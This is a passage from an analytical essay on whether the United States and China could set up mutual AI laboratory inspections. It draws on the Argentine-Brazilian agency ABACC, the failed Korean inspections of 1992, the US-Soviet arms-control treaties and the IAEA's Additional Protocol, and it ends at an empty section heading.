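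Much in American policy supports the sceptics' case. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

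Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" of AI is a bigger obstacle to a universal agency than to a bilateral one. An agreement in which American officials held half the votes would not put the United States under a world body, and Trump has shown that he likes dealing with Xi directly. His wish to stay ahead is a more serious obstacle, because it would count against any agreement that slowed American companies.

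In November Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent described an understanding on human control of military AI. That is a little more than one would expect from McGuire's remark. But Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Zhu Feng, a scholar of international relations at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the friendly summit would not change America's basic decision to compete with China. Neither the guardrails nor the military understanding includes inspections, so McGuire's estimate still looks right on that question.

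Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more room to approve talks. This complicates McGuire's argument, because a lead that makes a government unwilling to concede anything can also make it more open to talks.

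Several specialists respond to the sceptics by setting smaller goals for the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could support later cooperation. These are reasons to hold the dialogue, but they do not show that it will lead to inspections, since two governments could exchange views for years without admitting inspectors.

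### What a leader stands to lose

Even without any spying, the country that is behind in AI would probably learn more from an equal exchange of visits than the country that is ahead. The leader would therefore give up part of its advantage in return for reassurance. American visitors to a Chinese laboratory might see methods that American companies already knew, while Chinese visitors to an American laboratory might see methods new to Chinese companies.

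The commitment being inspected could also have drawbacks, which would depend on its form. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American developer is six months ahead of the best Chinese one.

| Commitment | What happens to the six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop when a model reaches an agreed level of capability | The American developer reaches it in March and waits. The Chinese developer reaches it in September, and the lead is gone |
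| Both countries stop on 1 March, wherever they are | The lead remains for as long as the halt lasts |
| Both countries test each model for two weeks before using it | Each loses two weeks, so the lead hardly changes if the models pass |

Washington would object to a common ceiling because it would let China draw level, while Beijing would object to a common stopping date because it would keep China in second place. McGuire's observation about China's hopes matters here because a government that believes it can close the gap has to treat a freeze as a loss, even if the freeze makes everyone safer.

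Testing before use avoids most of this trouble, which is an argument for making it the first commitment, but it would also do the least to slow the race. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can sometimes increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If a certificate from foreign inspectors had the same effect on companies, some of the benefit of testing would be lost.

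The leader would still benefit from inspections. American evaluators can download and test Chinese models with public weights, but not the models that Chinese companies keep for themselves. A visit might be the only reliable way to learn how those models behave. The United States might also need inspections to clear itself of suspicion. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Records that Chinese evaluators had already checked would be more convincing than assurances given by telephone.

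Whether those gains are large enough depends on how dangerous American officials think the next models will be. Protecting the lead will seem more important if they expect a useful technology with occasional accidents, but if they fear that one uncontrolled system could cripple both countries, it would be worth giving up a few months' advantage to know which systems are running in Shanghai.

### How much nuclear history can support

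Some critics think nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI in the first place, and Hatz collects their objections. A nuclear weapon has a narrow purpose, while the same AI model can write advertisements and find flaws in a power company's software. Software is harder to detect than uranium and changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade everyone of the danger.

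Belfield answers three of the complaints that writers have made about an "IAEA for AI".

- To those who say governments disagree about the risks, he replies that testing will supply the evidence, and that the main governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security.
- To those who say software is intangible, he replies that training it requires enormous and expensive buildings full of chips.
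- To those who say the IAEA itself has failed, he replies that most assessments find it successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

The second reply is the strongest for training, but it covers less of the danger once a finished model can be copied and run elsewhere. The first has held up only in part. Evaluators have produced a great deal of evidence since 2024. The two governments now discuss AI risks but have not agreed on what level of risk should stop a developer.

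Hatz finds the comparison useful despite these differences. She says that copying a nuclear policy requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology in the ways that made the policy work, but learning from one requires only some common ground. Many of the writers she surveys conclude against copying any single institution for AI, and several would combine parts of different ones.

Some parts of ABACC would transfer to AI more easily than others. The rule that inspectors report to a joint secretariat addresses suspicion between governments, which is much the same whether the subject is uranium or software. The material balance relies on weighing nuclear material, so an AI agreement would need a replacement. Borrowing inspectors from industry falls somewhere in between, because it worked in a nuclear sector with strong state bodies but would be awkward among competing private companies.

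The comparison also depends on timing. Hatz notes that researchers first compared AI with the 1940s, when scientists were still discovering what was possible, and later with the age of treaties and inspections. She suggests that the best parallel may change faster than scholars can study it. ABACC dates from the later period. By 1991 inspectors had decades of practice in measuring nuclear material, so Argentina and Brazil could disagree about politics without also having to develop the methods of measurement.

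Her survey also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn about drawing conclusions from one example and about biases in the historical record, and Ord, who observes that history offers no direct way to see what would otherwise have happened. These warnings apply especially to ABACC, since there is no second agency of its kind to compare it with. We cannot know whether the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil would have faded anyway if ABACC had not been created in 1991.

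## Whether trust has to come before inspection

The history of Argentina and Brazil is weaker evidence than it seems that trust has to come before inspection. Their rivalry had eased a good deal by the time ABACC opened in 1991. Brazilian engineers had first toured an Argentine nuclear power station 18 years earlier, and each country's president had visited the other's secret enrichment plant. A sceptic can therefore argue that inspection came at the end of a long reconciliation, and that the United States and China would have to go through the earlier stages too. But some of those stages did little to bring inspections about, and American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases while their countries were still preparing for war.

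### Engineers and rejected plans

The two foreign ministries began discussing nuclear cooperation in 1967 but stopped in 1970, as a dispute over hydroelectric dams worsened. Brazil and Paraguay planned to dam the Paraná river at Itaipu. Argentina feared this would reduce the flow to Corpus Christi, a dam it was planning with Paraguay further downstream.

Engineers kept in touch anyway. Julius Wilberg of Brazil visited the Atucha power station, near Buenos Aires, in 1973, and a group from Brazil's war college came in 1974. The plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, told the Brazilians that each country could learn from the other, since Argentina had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium and Brazil had chosen enriched uranium. He also thought working together would answer foreign accusations that either country wanted a bomb. Those suspicions were growing because India had tested a nuclear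 explosive weeks before the 1974 visit.

*“A verification cotton” between crystals* reports that Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits of Cosentino's idea in a memorandum to President Ernesto Geisel. Geisel wrote on it that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would be possible only after the two countries had resolved their pending issues, including the Itaipu dam. The engineers had built up goodwill, but they could not change policy while the dam dispute lasted.

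Foreigners proposed inspections before Argentina or Brazil did. In 1974 West German officials, who hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors, suggested a South American inspection body modelled on Euratom and called SUDATOM. The two countries would be its first members, and others in the region could join. The Germans expected a local body to reduce the cost of inspections and make it easier to export sensitive technology to a country outside the NPT. The Brazilians were not convinced, and in 1976 they accepted IAEA inspection of the plants in the German deal instead.

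In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, took a proposal closer to the eventual arrangement to both capitals. He suggested that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants, without having to join the NPT. Argentine officials liked the plan, partly because it might ease a dispute with Canada, a nuclear supplier that had tightened its terms after India's nuclear test. Brazilian officials dismissed it as Findley's private initiative, and President Jimmy Carter's administration was also sceptical.

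The basic idea of ABACC existed 14 years before the agency did. The dam dispute may not have been Brazil's only reason for refusing it. The German deal promised Brazil the technology for every stage of making and reprocessing nuclear fuel, and as long as that promise held, Brazil had little to gain from letting Argentine inspectors in.

### The generals settle the dams

In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead. Seven months later João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president in more than 40 years to visit Argentina, and the two governments, both military dictatorships, signed their nuclear cooperation agreement. This is the clearest case of cause and effect in the history, because Geisel had named the condition five years in advance and cooperation followed soon after the governments met it.

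The settlement removed an obstacle, but the two governments also needed a reason to cooperate. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that American policy gave them one. His sources were declassified documents and a three-day group interview with former officials. In 1977 Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil, while Argentina was arguing with Washington over the terms for buying its third power reactor. Officers and diplomats in both countries came to see cooperation as protection from this pressure.

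The 1980 agreement provided for exchanges of experts and technology, but not for inspections. By then both governments had started secret projects to enrich uranium. Former officials later blamed those projects on Carter's restrictions, which had also pushed the two countries closer together.

### A war and two letters

In 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, which Argentines call the Malvinas, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Brazil was officially neutral but helped Argentina. It took over Argentine consular work in Britain, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. A British nuclear-powered submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, causing nearly half of Argentina's deaths in the war.

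Military planners in both countries then began to worry more about powers from other continents than about each other. By 1984, according to Spektor, Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. Brazil's help probably did more to change Argentine officers' minds than the engineers' visits had, because Brazil took some risk with Britain to provide it.

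Defeat also brought down the Argentine dictatorship. In November 1983, shortly before handing over power, it announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu. Spektor writes in Americas Quarterly (2015) that it first sent Figueiredo a private letter, which the Brazilians welcomed. They still stepped up their own enrichment work. In 1987 Brazil's president also wrote to his Argentine counterpart before announcing Brazil's success. Each government therefore heard the other's news before it became public, but neither letter provided for inspections.

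### Civilian presidents and the shafts at Cachimbo

Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's civilian president in December 1983 and made mutual inspection his government's policy. In May 1985 his foreign minister proposed a system of control between Argentina and Brazil that would be independent of the IAEA but credible to it. Alfonsín wanted to reassure the world about Argentina's intentions without joining the NPT, which his government considered unfair.

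José Sarney had just become Brazil's first civilian president since 1964. He and Alfonsín met at Iguaçu that November and signed a declaration on nuclear policy, which set up a joint working group but no inspections. Brazil's armed forces ran the secret enrichment work, and Sarney was not strong enough to open it to Argentina over their objections.

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled shafts for testing nuclear explosives at Cachimbo, in the north of the country. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. It kept denying that there was a test site until 1990, when Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to Cachimbo and symbolically closed it with a spadeful of lime.

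Alfonsín's government continued the talks although it had reason to doubt what Brazil had told it. Spektor's evidence suggests that it could be patient because it had its own information about what Brazil was able to do, not because it trusted Brazil. The Argentines knew that the Brazilian programme was small and that Brazil's army, navy and air force were competing over it, so they had little fear of a Brazilian bomb.

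The presidents then toured each other's nuclear plants. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Aramar in April 1988. That November Sarney went to Ezeiza, where Argentina was building a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. A president on a tour cannot tell how much uranium a plant holds or how enriched it is, so the visits were nearly worthless as verification. They were more useful at home, because once a president had shown a secret plant to a foreign leader, it was harder for the officers who ran it to claim that civilians had no business there.

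Collor removed the last obstacle inside Brazil by ending the armed forces' secret programme and putting the plan for a nuclear submarine under civilian oversight. He and Carlos Menem, elected president of Argentina in 1989, had both promised to control inflation. Both also wanted foreign investment, which suspicion about the two countries' nuclear programmes was discouraging. Specialists from both countries spent about a year drafting the Common System. Marzo, who was one of them, recalled that they already knew each other from a training course. The presidents could then create an agency to apply the system's accounting rules.

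Inspections did not end the suspicion between Brazil and Argentina, though Spektor judges that the two countries' arrangements have managed it. In 2009, according to an American diplomatic cable he quotes, Argentine officials were still considering what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons. They thought Argentina might respond with an impressive peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

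### Why historians disagree

Historians disagree about how serious the nuclear rivalry was. Some see a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions alarm the other into taking more. On that view, Argentina sought an agreement in the 1980s because it was falling behind Brazil and wanted to constrain its stronger neighbour. Others think neither country much feared the other's nuclear programme. American intelligence analysts did fear a race, and warned in 1982 that an Argentine bomb could prompt Brazil to build one as fast as possible.

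The group interview that Spektor helped run in 2012 produced two different accounts. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry between the two countries that never became a nuclear one. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, which introduces the published interviews, describes Sarney and Alfonsín taking "a leap of faith" in the face of three crises: the dams, the Argentine enrichment announcement and Cachimbo.

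The dates support the Birmingham account. The military governments had settled the dam dispute more than five years before Sarney took office, and the enrichment announcement came before either Alfonsín or Sarney was president. The remaining case is Cachimbo, where Argentina had good information and so needed only a small leap of trust.

There is also a dispute about who deserves the credit. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) gives much of it to democracy and to physicists. In December 1983 the two countries' physics societies jointly asked their governments for an agreement on nuclear collaboration and mutual control, and they then issued a joint declaration every year. Fernando de Souza Barros, one of the paper's four authors, signed the 1983 appeal as president of the Brazilian society, so the paper is partly a participant's account. Findley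 had put the same idea to both governments six years before the appeal. It is more certain that the scientists helped by knowing each other well enough to write the accounting rules together.

Military governments made the agreements of 1979 and 1980, so democracy cannot explain how cooperation began. Democracy is a better explanation for the inspections, which neither country's generals ever accepted, but Brazil had a civilian president for five years before agreeing to them. The most important factor seems to have been whether the president could give orders to the people who held the secrets, which Collor could do but Sarney could not do reliably.

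Luiza Januário, writing in The Loop, argues that ABACC grew mainly out of the two countries' shared view that the nuclear order was unjust. Their resentment of the NPT explains why they worked together and later preferred their own agency to joining the treaty, but not why they let inspectors in. They had resisted outside pressure together for ten years without allowing inspections.

The economic cost of refusing inspections may explain why Brazil and Argentina came to accept them. Freire Junior and colleagues note that American trade embargoes in the 1980s led Brazilian companies to favour international inspections, and by 1990 both governments badly needed foreign money. Most plausibly, resentment of outside pressure started the cooperation, and the growing economic cost of isolation then led the two countries to add inspections.

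### What ABACC's directors thought it took

Orpet Peixoto and Sonia Fernández Moreno, the two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed, named three conditions that had made the agency possible:

- The two countries had aligned their technical systems.
- Their political and military leaders had built up confidence in each other.
- Both countries were willing to accept the stricter demands of an inspection agency.

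Fernández Moreno had doubts about exporting the model because she thought its history was unique. Confidence between the two countries began among engineers and technicians and only later reached national leaders. Peixoto worried about the technical groundwork, since working groups had spent years making the two countries' accounting systems compatible before anyone could make the political decision to create ABACC.

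Both directors also thought that many governments would rather join a nuclear-weapon-free zone, where countries promise not to have nuclear weapons, than submit to a rigorous inspectorate. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones and two in ABACC.

ABACC has one modest link to a region where rivals might copy it, a cooperation agreement with South Korea's nuclear control institute. The agreement dates from 2006 and covers exchanges of technical information and short visits to plants, but it does not include North Korea. Dunlap thinks an ABACC-type agency is unlikely in Korea or the Middle East, because in each region one side has nuclear weapons and its rival does not. He sees slightly better prospects for India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, although neither has shown much interest in inspections.

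His reasoning is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, which both have advanced AI. The directors' conditions are less encouraging, but they were describing how their own agency came about. Two good cases can test whether other rivals need the same conditions.

### The Korean inspections that never happened

In December 1991, the month Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement, North and South Korea agreed to keep nuclear weapons off their peninsula and to inspect each other. They also promised to have no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. A joint commission met 13 times between March 1992 and January 1993 to work out how to carry out the inspections, but no inspection ever took place.

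The trouble with inspections between North and South Korea began with wording that let either government refuse any site. Under the text published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1992), each side would inspect places "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". Argentina and Brazil did not give themselves this option, because the Common System covers all the nuclear material in both countries.

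The two Koreas also wanted to inspect different sites. South Korea wanted access to the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where it suspected the North of building a reprocessing plant. North Korea wanted to search American military bases in the South to check that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from them. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon, 2015) explains that the South thought this exchange unfair because its nuclear plants had been open to the IAEA since 1975, while no outsider had inspected the bases. The South was willing to exchange inspections of nuclear plants, or of military bases, but not to exchange access to a base for access to a plant.

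In December 1991, South Korea proposed starting small, with each side opening one airbase and one civilian nuclear site by the end of January. North Korea put off the discussion. When the commission met, the demands grew, and NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization* records them meeting by meeting.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 March 1992 | The South proposes four regular and 12 special inspections a year |
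| 1 April | The South asks for at least 16 regular and 40 special inspections a year. The North offers only Yongbyon, in return for access to every American base |
| 15 May | The South asks for special inspections at 24 hours' notice |
| June | The South says that the North is building a reprocessing plant. The North calls it a "radiochemical laboratory" |
| September | The North demands an end to Team Spirit, the annual American and South Korean military exercise |
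| November | The South asks for at least one inspection before it will cancel the exercise, and the North refuses |
| January 1993 | The commission holds its last meeting |

In two weeks South Korea raised its request from 16 inspections a year to 56. That is about half of ABACC's yearly total, a very large opening demand between governments that had never inspected each other. South Korea may have wanted to be sure of catching a determined cheat, but its request made the first stage of inspections as difficult as the last.

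More trust would have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. Cheon writes that the suspicions about a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon later proved correct. If so, North Korea had promised to give up a plant it was building, and it had good reason to prolong the argument over procedure. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The talks also suffered because neither side could keep them separate from other disputes. South Korea had cancelled the 1992 exercise as a gesture. Once it threatened to hold the next one, each government wanted the other to move first, and the inspections became one more thing to bargain with. The South also could not grant some of what the North wanted, because the bases and the weapons were American.

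### American inspectors at Soviet missile bases

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other less in the 1980s than Argentina and Brazil did, and they had far more to fear, since each had thousands of nuclear warheads that could reach the other's cities. They still began inspecting each other in 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and inspections continued under START and New START.

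| | INF | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| What each side accepted | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
| Short-notice inspections allowed to each side | 20 a year at first, falling to 10 | Up to 28 a year | Up to 18 a year |
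| How inspections ended | On schedule in 2001 | When the treaty expired | Both sides paused them in 2020 and never resumed |

In each case, both governments wanted something specific. Before the INF treaty, the Americans and their allies wanted to get rid of the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the Soviets wanted to get rid of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

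In the START talks, the Americans wanted fewer of the large Soviet missiles that carried many warheads, and the Soviets hoped to restrain American work on missile defence. By the time of New START, both sides most wanted a reliable count of each other's weapons. They carried out 328 inspections under that treaty in a little over nine years, almost as many as it allowed. Neither side would have used nearly all its inspections if it had been willing to take the other's word.

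Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of these three treaties. He writes that there were at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and that the other side detected them all. His finding covers more than inspections, because each country also had satellites, radar and probably spies. Both countries had relied on satellites alone for their first limits on missiles, in 1972, so the inspectors who came later were checking declarations that their governments could already compare with photographs.

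Trust played some part. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the Soviet Union, which had long condemned inspections as spying, first accepted them in 1986 for military exercises. The two countries then extended inspections to intermediate-range missiles, and only later to the long-range missiles that mattered most to their security. Baker applies this history to AI. Because every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one, he recommends building an incomplete system first and leaving room to expand it.

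The United States and the Soviet Union did without the long cooperation between specialists that Fernández Moreno considered essential to ABACC, and relied on detailed rules instead. The INF treaty listed the sites open to inspection, the number of visits, the notice an inspector had to give and what the host had to show. The two Koreas signed their agreement before settling these details, which they left to a commission.

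#### How the treaties ended

The INF treaty remained in force after its inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years it provided for ran out. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not stop China from building missiles of the same type, which shows that a third country can strain an agreement between two others.

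START expired in December 2009 at the end of its 15-year term. Its successor was not yet in force, so the United States and Russia had no inspections for 14 months. Inspections then resumed without much difficulty because both governments still wanted them.

The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but by the time inspectors could travel again, Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was arming the Ukrainians. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty, which allowed only one extension, expired on 5 February 2026.

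The United States and its rival, first the Soviet Union and then Russia, inspected each other from 1988 to 2020 with one short gap, nearly as long as ABACC has operated. Their inspections survived the Soviet collapse and many smaller disputes, but not the war in Ukraine, in which the United States armed Ukraine against Russia. Nobody knows whether ABACC would survive such a conflict, because Argentina and Brazil have had no comparable quarrel since they founded it.

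### Which case the United States and China resemble

The attitude of the United States and China toward each other most resembles that of the Cold War superpowers. Each expects the other to keep developing AI and to cheat if it can. They lack the outside pressure that brought Argentina and Brazil together, since no third country can deny advanced AI to both of them. A shared fear would have to bring them together instead, as the fear of nuclear war did for Washington and Moscow.

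The level of trust between the United States and China affects what kind of inspection they could begin with. Argentina and Brazil put their inspectors under a joint secretariat after a decade of formal nuclear cooperation, and the United States and the Soviet Union never did so. On this evidence, separate national inspections with precise rules are a more realistic first step for the United States and China than a joint agency like ABACC, although a joint agency would be better at preventing an anomaly from becoming a diplomatic crisis.

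The contacts between American and Chinese AI specialists look like those between Argentina and Brazil in 1974. Researchers meet and find much in common, but their governments have a larger dispute to settle. That dispute may now be over advanced chips, as it was then over the Itaipu dam. If so, a settlement on chips would do more for inspections than another round of expert meetings, though experts would still have to write the rules afterwards.

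President Sarney of Brazil could sign declarations and tour nuclear plants, but he could not make the armed forces open their programme to inspectors. An American president who promised China access to an AI laboratory would have similar difficulty with the private company that owned it. China's leaders have more control over their companies. Brazil's experience suggests that inspections depend more on this kind of control than on whether a country is a democracy, so China's political system need not rule out inspections.

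The Korean case is the worrying precedent, because the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026 are, like the Korean declaration, a principle without procedures. The AI dialogue is also as closely tied to trade as the Korean talks were to military exercises. The United States and China have more similar things to offer each other than the Koreas had, since both have laboratories and data centres. That advantage would disappear if China asked for chips in return for admitting inspectors, or if the United States demanded visits to Chinese data centres while refusing them at home. The two countries could lower the risk by agreeing on the sites and the number of visits before announcing anything, and by starting with one site on each side, as South Korea suggested.

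The relative strength of the United States and China in AI is harder to match to a precedent. The Soviet Union accepted inspections when its arsenal was about as large as the American one. China declined to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia in 2020 on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller. If the Chinese government felt nearly equal in AI, it might accept visits that it would refuse in the nuclear field, but it would probably decline again if it felt well behind.

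Both successful precedents were slow. Fourteen years passed between Findley's proposal and the founding of ABACC, and 16 between the first Soviet-American limits on missiles and the first INF inspections. The countries spent much of that time waiting for political conditions to change, which no inspection plan can speed up. But the Argentine and Brazilian specialists used part of it to work on the accounting rules, which were nearly finished when Collor and Menem were ready to act.

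## Whether a two-country agency can satisfy other states

ABACC has worked alongside the IAEA for nearly all of its history, so it is only a partial precedent for a US-Chinese AI agency that would precede or replace a universal one. Even in the two years or so before the Quadripartite Agreement took effect in 1994, the IAEA was visiting some plants under older agreements, such as the one covering Brazil's purchases from West Germany.

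Argentina and Brazil have asked other governments to accept ABACC and the IAEA together in place of the Additional Protocol, a stricter arrangement that gives the IAEA wider access to information and sites. Nobody has asked those governments to accept ABACC in place of the IAEA, so their response to this request is the best available evidence of how far outsiders will rely on a two-country agency.

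### Two agencies at the same plant

The Quadripartite Agreement gives the IAEA the right to inspect all the nuclear material in both countries, including material that ABACC has just checked. The IAEA proposes inspectors from its own staff, and the two governments can object to any of them through ABACC. If repeated objections impeded inspections, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors could act.

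Article 3 requires the two agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication, and a protocol to the agreement explains how. ABACC sends the IAEA a report on every inspection. When the IAEA decides how often to visit a plant, it considers whether ABACC reports promptly and whether ABACC's figures match its own measurements. Good work by ABACC can reduce the number of IAEA visits, which gives both governments a reason to keep their agency competent. If ABACC stopped sending reports or skipped inspections, the agreed level of IAEA inspection would no longer apply, and a committee of the two agencies and the two governments would have to reconsider it.

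The agencies also take samples of nuclear material together, from the same randomly chosen containers. This saves work, but it gives outsiders less extra assurance than two separate selections would. In the earlier example of an operator who had emptied five of 100 drums, inspectors who tested 20 drums had a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. If ABACC and the IAEA each chose 20 drums separately, the chance that at least one agency would find an empty drum would be

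1 − 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.90.

If both agencies test the same 20 drums, the chance of finding an empty one stays at 68 per cent. The IAEA's presence then protects mainly against a false report, because Argentina and Brazil could not agree to overlook an empty drum with its inspectors there.

The protocol requires each agency to reach its own conclusions. The IAEA can take its own measurements, arrange to use its own instruments and make some visits without warning. It then tells ABACC how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant and how accurate that figure is.

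Suppose a large amount of uranium was missing from a Brazilian plant, and ABACC's commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians could not agree whether Brazil had broken the bilateral treaty. The two governments could not keep the matter to themselves, because other people would also have a duty or right to report it.

| What has happened | Who reports it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| ABACC has completed an inspection | ABACC | The IAEA |
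| ABACC believes that more material may be missing than an agreed limit allows | ABACC, without delay | The IAEA |
| ABACC's commission has found a breach of the bilateral treaty | The commission | Both governments |
| The IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material | The IAEA's director general | The Board of Governors |
| The board agrees that the IAEA cannot verify this | The board, if it chooses | All IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly |

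Under Article 15, the IAEA's board can act without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that none has occurred, but it must first give the government concerned every reasonable chance to reassure it. Most disputes go to arbitrators under Article 22, but this finding is exempt. A government under suspicion would therefore gain little by blocking a decision inside ABACC.

Article 26 of the Quadripartite Agreement weakens the IAEA's position, because the agreement lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil remain parties to their bilateral treaty. If Argentina ended that treaty because Brazil had cheated, the Quadripartite Agreement would end too. Some older agreements for particular plants might revive, and the NPT would oblige both countries to negotiate new agreements with the IAEA. But in the meantime the IAEA could lose much of its access, just when other governments were most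 worried.

### The treaties that followed

ABACC had largely adopted the IAEA's methods, but Marzo has recalled that it took about three years to persuade even the IAEA's staff that the new agency was competent.

Argentina and Brazil then made the same promise to the rest of the world that they had made to each other. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina ratified it in January 1994. Brazil had ratified it in the 1960s on terms that kept the treaty from taking effect there until other countries had joined, and waived those terms in May 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

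ABACC probably made these steps easier. Neither country had to admit a new set of inspectors, because the IAEA was already checking all their nuclear material. Brazil's government still described the Quadripartite Agreement as the legal framework for IAEA inspections in the country in a working paper for the 2022 NPT conference (Brazil, 2022). But if the bilateral treaty had been enough to satisfy other states, neither country would have had much reason to join the NPT, which both had criticised for decades.

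Euratom, the European system, also started with a small group, and it operated for more than a decade before its agreement with the IAEA took effect. Its inspectors began checking civil nuclear plants around 1960, and the agreement took effect in 1977. Outsiders did not accept Euratom's inspections as sufficient. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that West Germany's own allies would be inspecting it. The settlement kept Euratom's inspectors and added the IAEA's.

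Euratom and ABACC both now work as partners of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but collusion would be harder in Euratom. A government that wanted to hide something there would have to get past staff from many of the 27 member countries, while in ABACC it would need the help of only one neighbour. Yet even Euratom's larger membership did not satisfy a rival outside it, which suggests that adding a few friendly countries to a US-Chinese agency would not satisfy every other state either.

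ABACC argues that regional agencies will become more useful to the IAEA. Its *General Statement of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025) predicts that new small reactors and growing stores of used fuel will strain the IAEA's resources, and says that regional inspectors could take on some of the work. ABACC has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument does suggest that a US-Chinese agency could continue after a universal one opened and share inspections with it, rather than only preceding or replacing it.

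### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA adopted its model for the Additional Protocol in 1997, after learning that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from IAEA inspectors. A country that accepts the full model must tell the IAEA about its nuclear research, trade and uranium production. It must also let inspectors into places where it has not declared any nuclear material.

Brazil maintains that its arrangement is already among the most robust in the world, because two agencies, ABACC and the IAEA, inspect its plants. That is a good argument about declared material, but the agencies check the same 75 sites and can confirm each other's figures without noticing an undeclared site. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection at another location, but it needs the agreement of ABACC and the government concerned. If they refuse, the IAEA has to settle the dispute through its board or arbitration.

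The IAEA's yearly conclusion about Brazil also covers only declared nuclear material. According to Brazil's paper, the IAEA has found no indication that anyone diverted this material. In a country with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material has remained in peaceful use.

#### What the nuclear suppliers accepted

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, had to confront this question. In 2011 the group decided that members should transfer technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel only to countries with an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil, both members, insisted that the group recognize ABACC.

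The Carnegie Endowment described the compromise in a 2016 study of the agency's future. A country without an Additional Protocol can qualify if it already works with the IAEA on suitable inspections. A regional system like ABACC's counts towards this if the IAEA's board has approved it. The exception lasts until the country has one.

Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had accepted ABACC's safeguards as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". Piet de Klerk, who chaired the group, said that the protocol was still the norm. The group's rule accepts such safeguards "pending" the protocol, which supports de Klerk's reading because it implies that the country is expected to sign. But the group set no deadline, and 15 years later neither Argentina nor Brazil appears to have signed.

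This is the closest ABACC has come to replacing anything. Other governments accepted it for one purpose, only in combination with the IAEA, and under an exception that two members of the group had demanded. They seem to have expected the exception to end. This case offers little support for the idea that they would accept a two-country agency with no outside check.

#### Where the two countries stand

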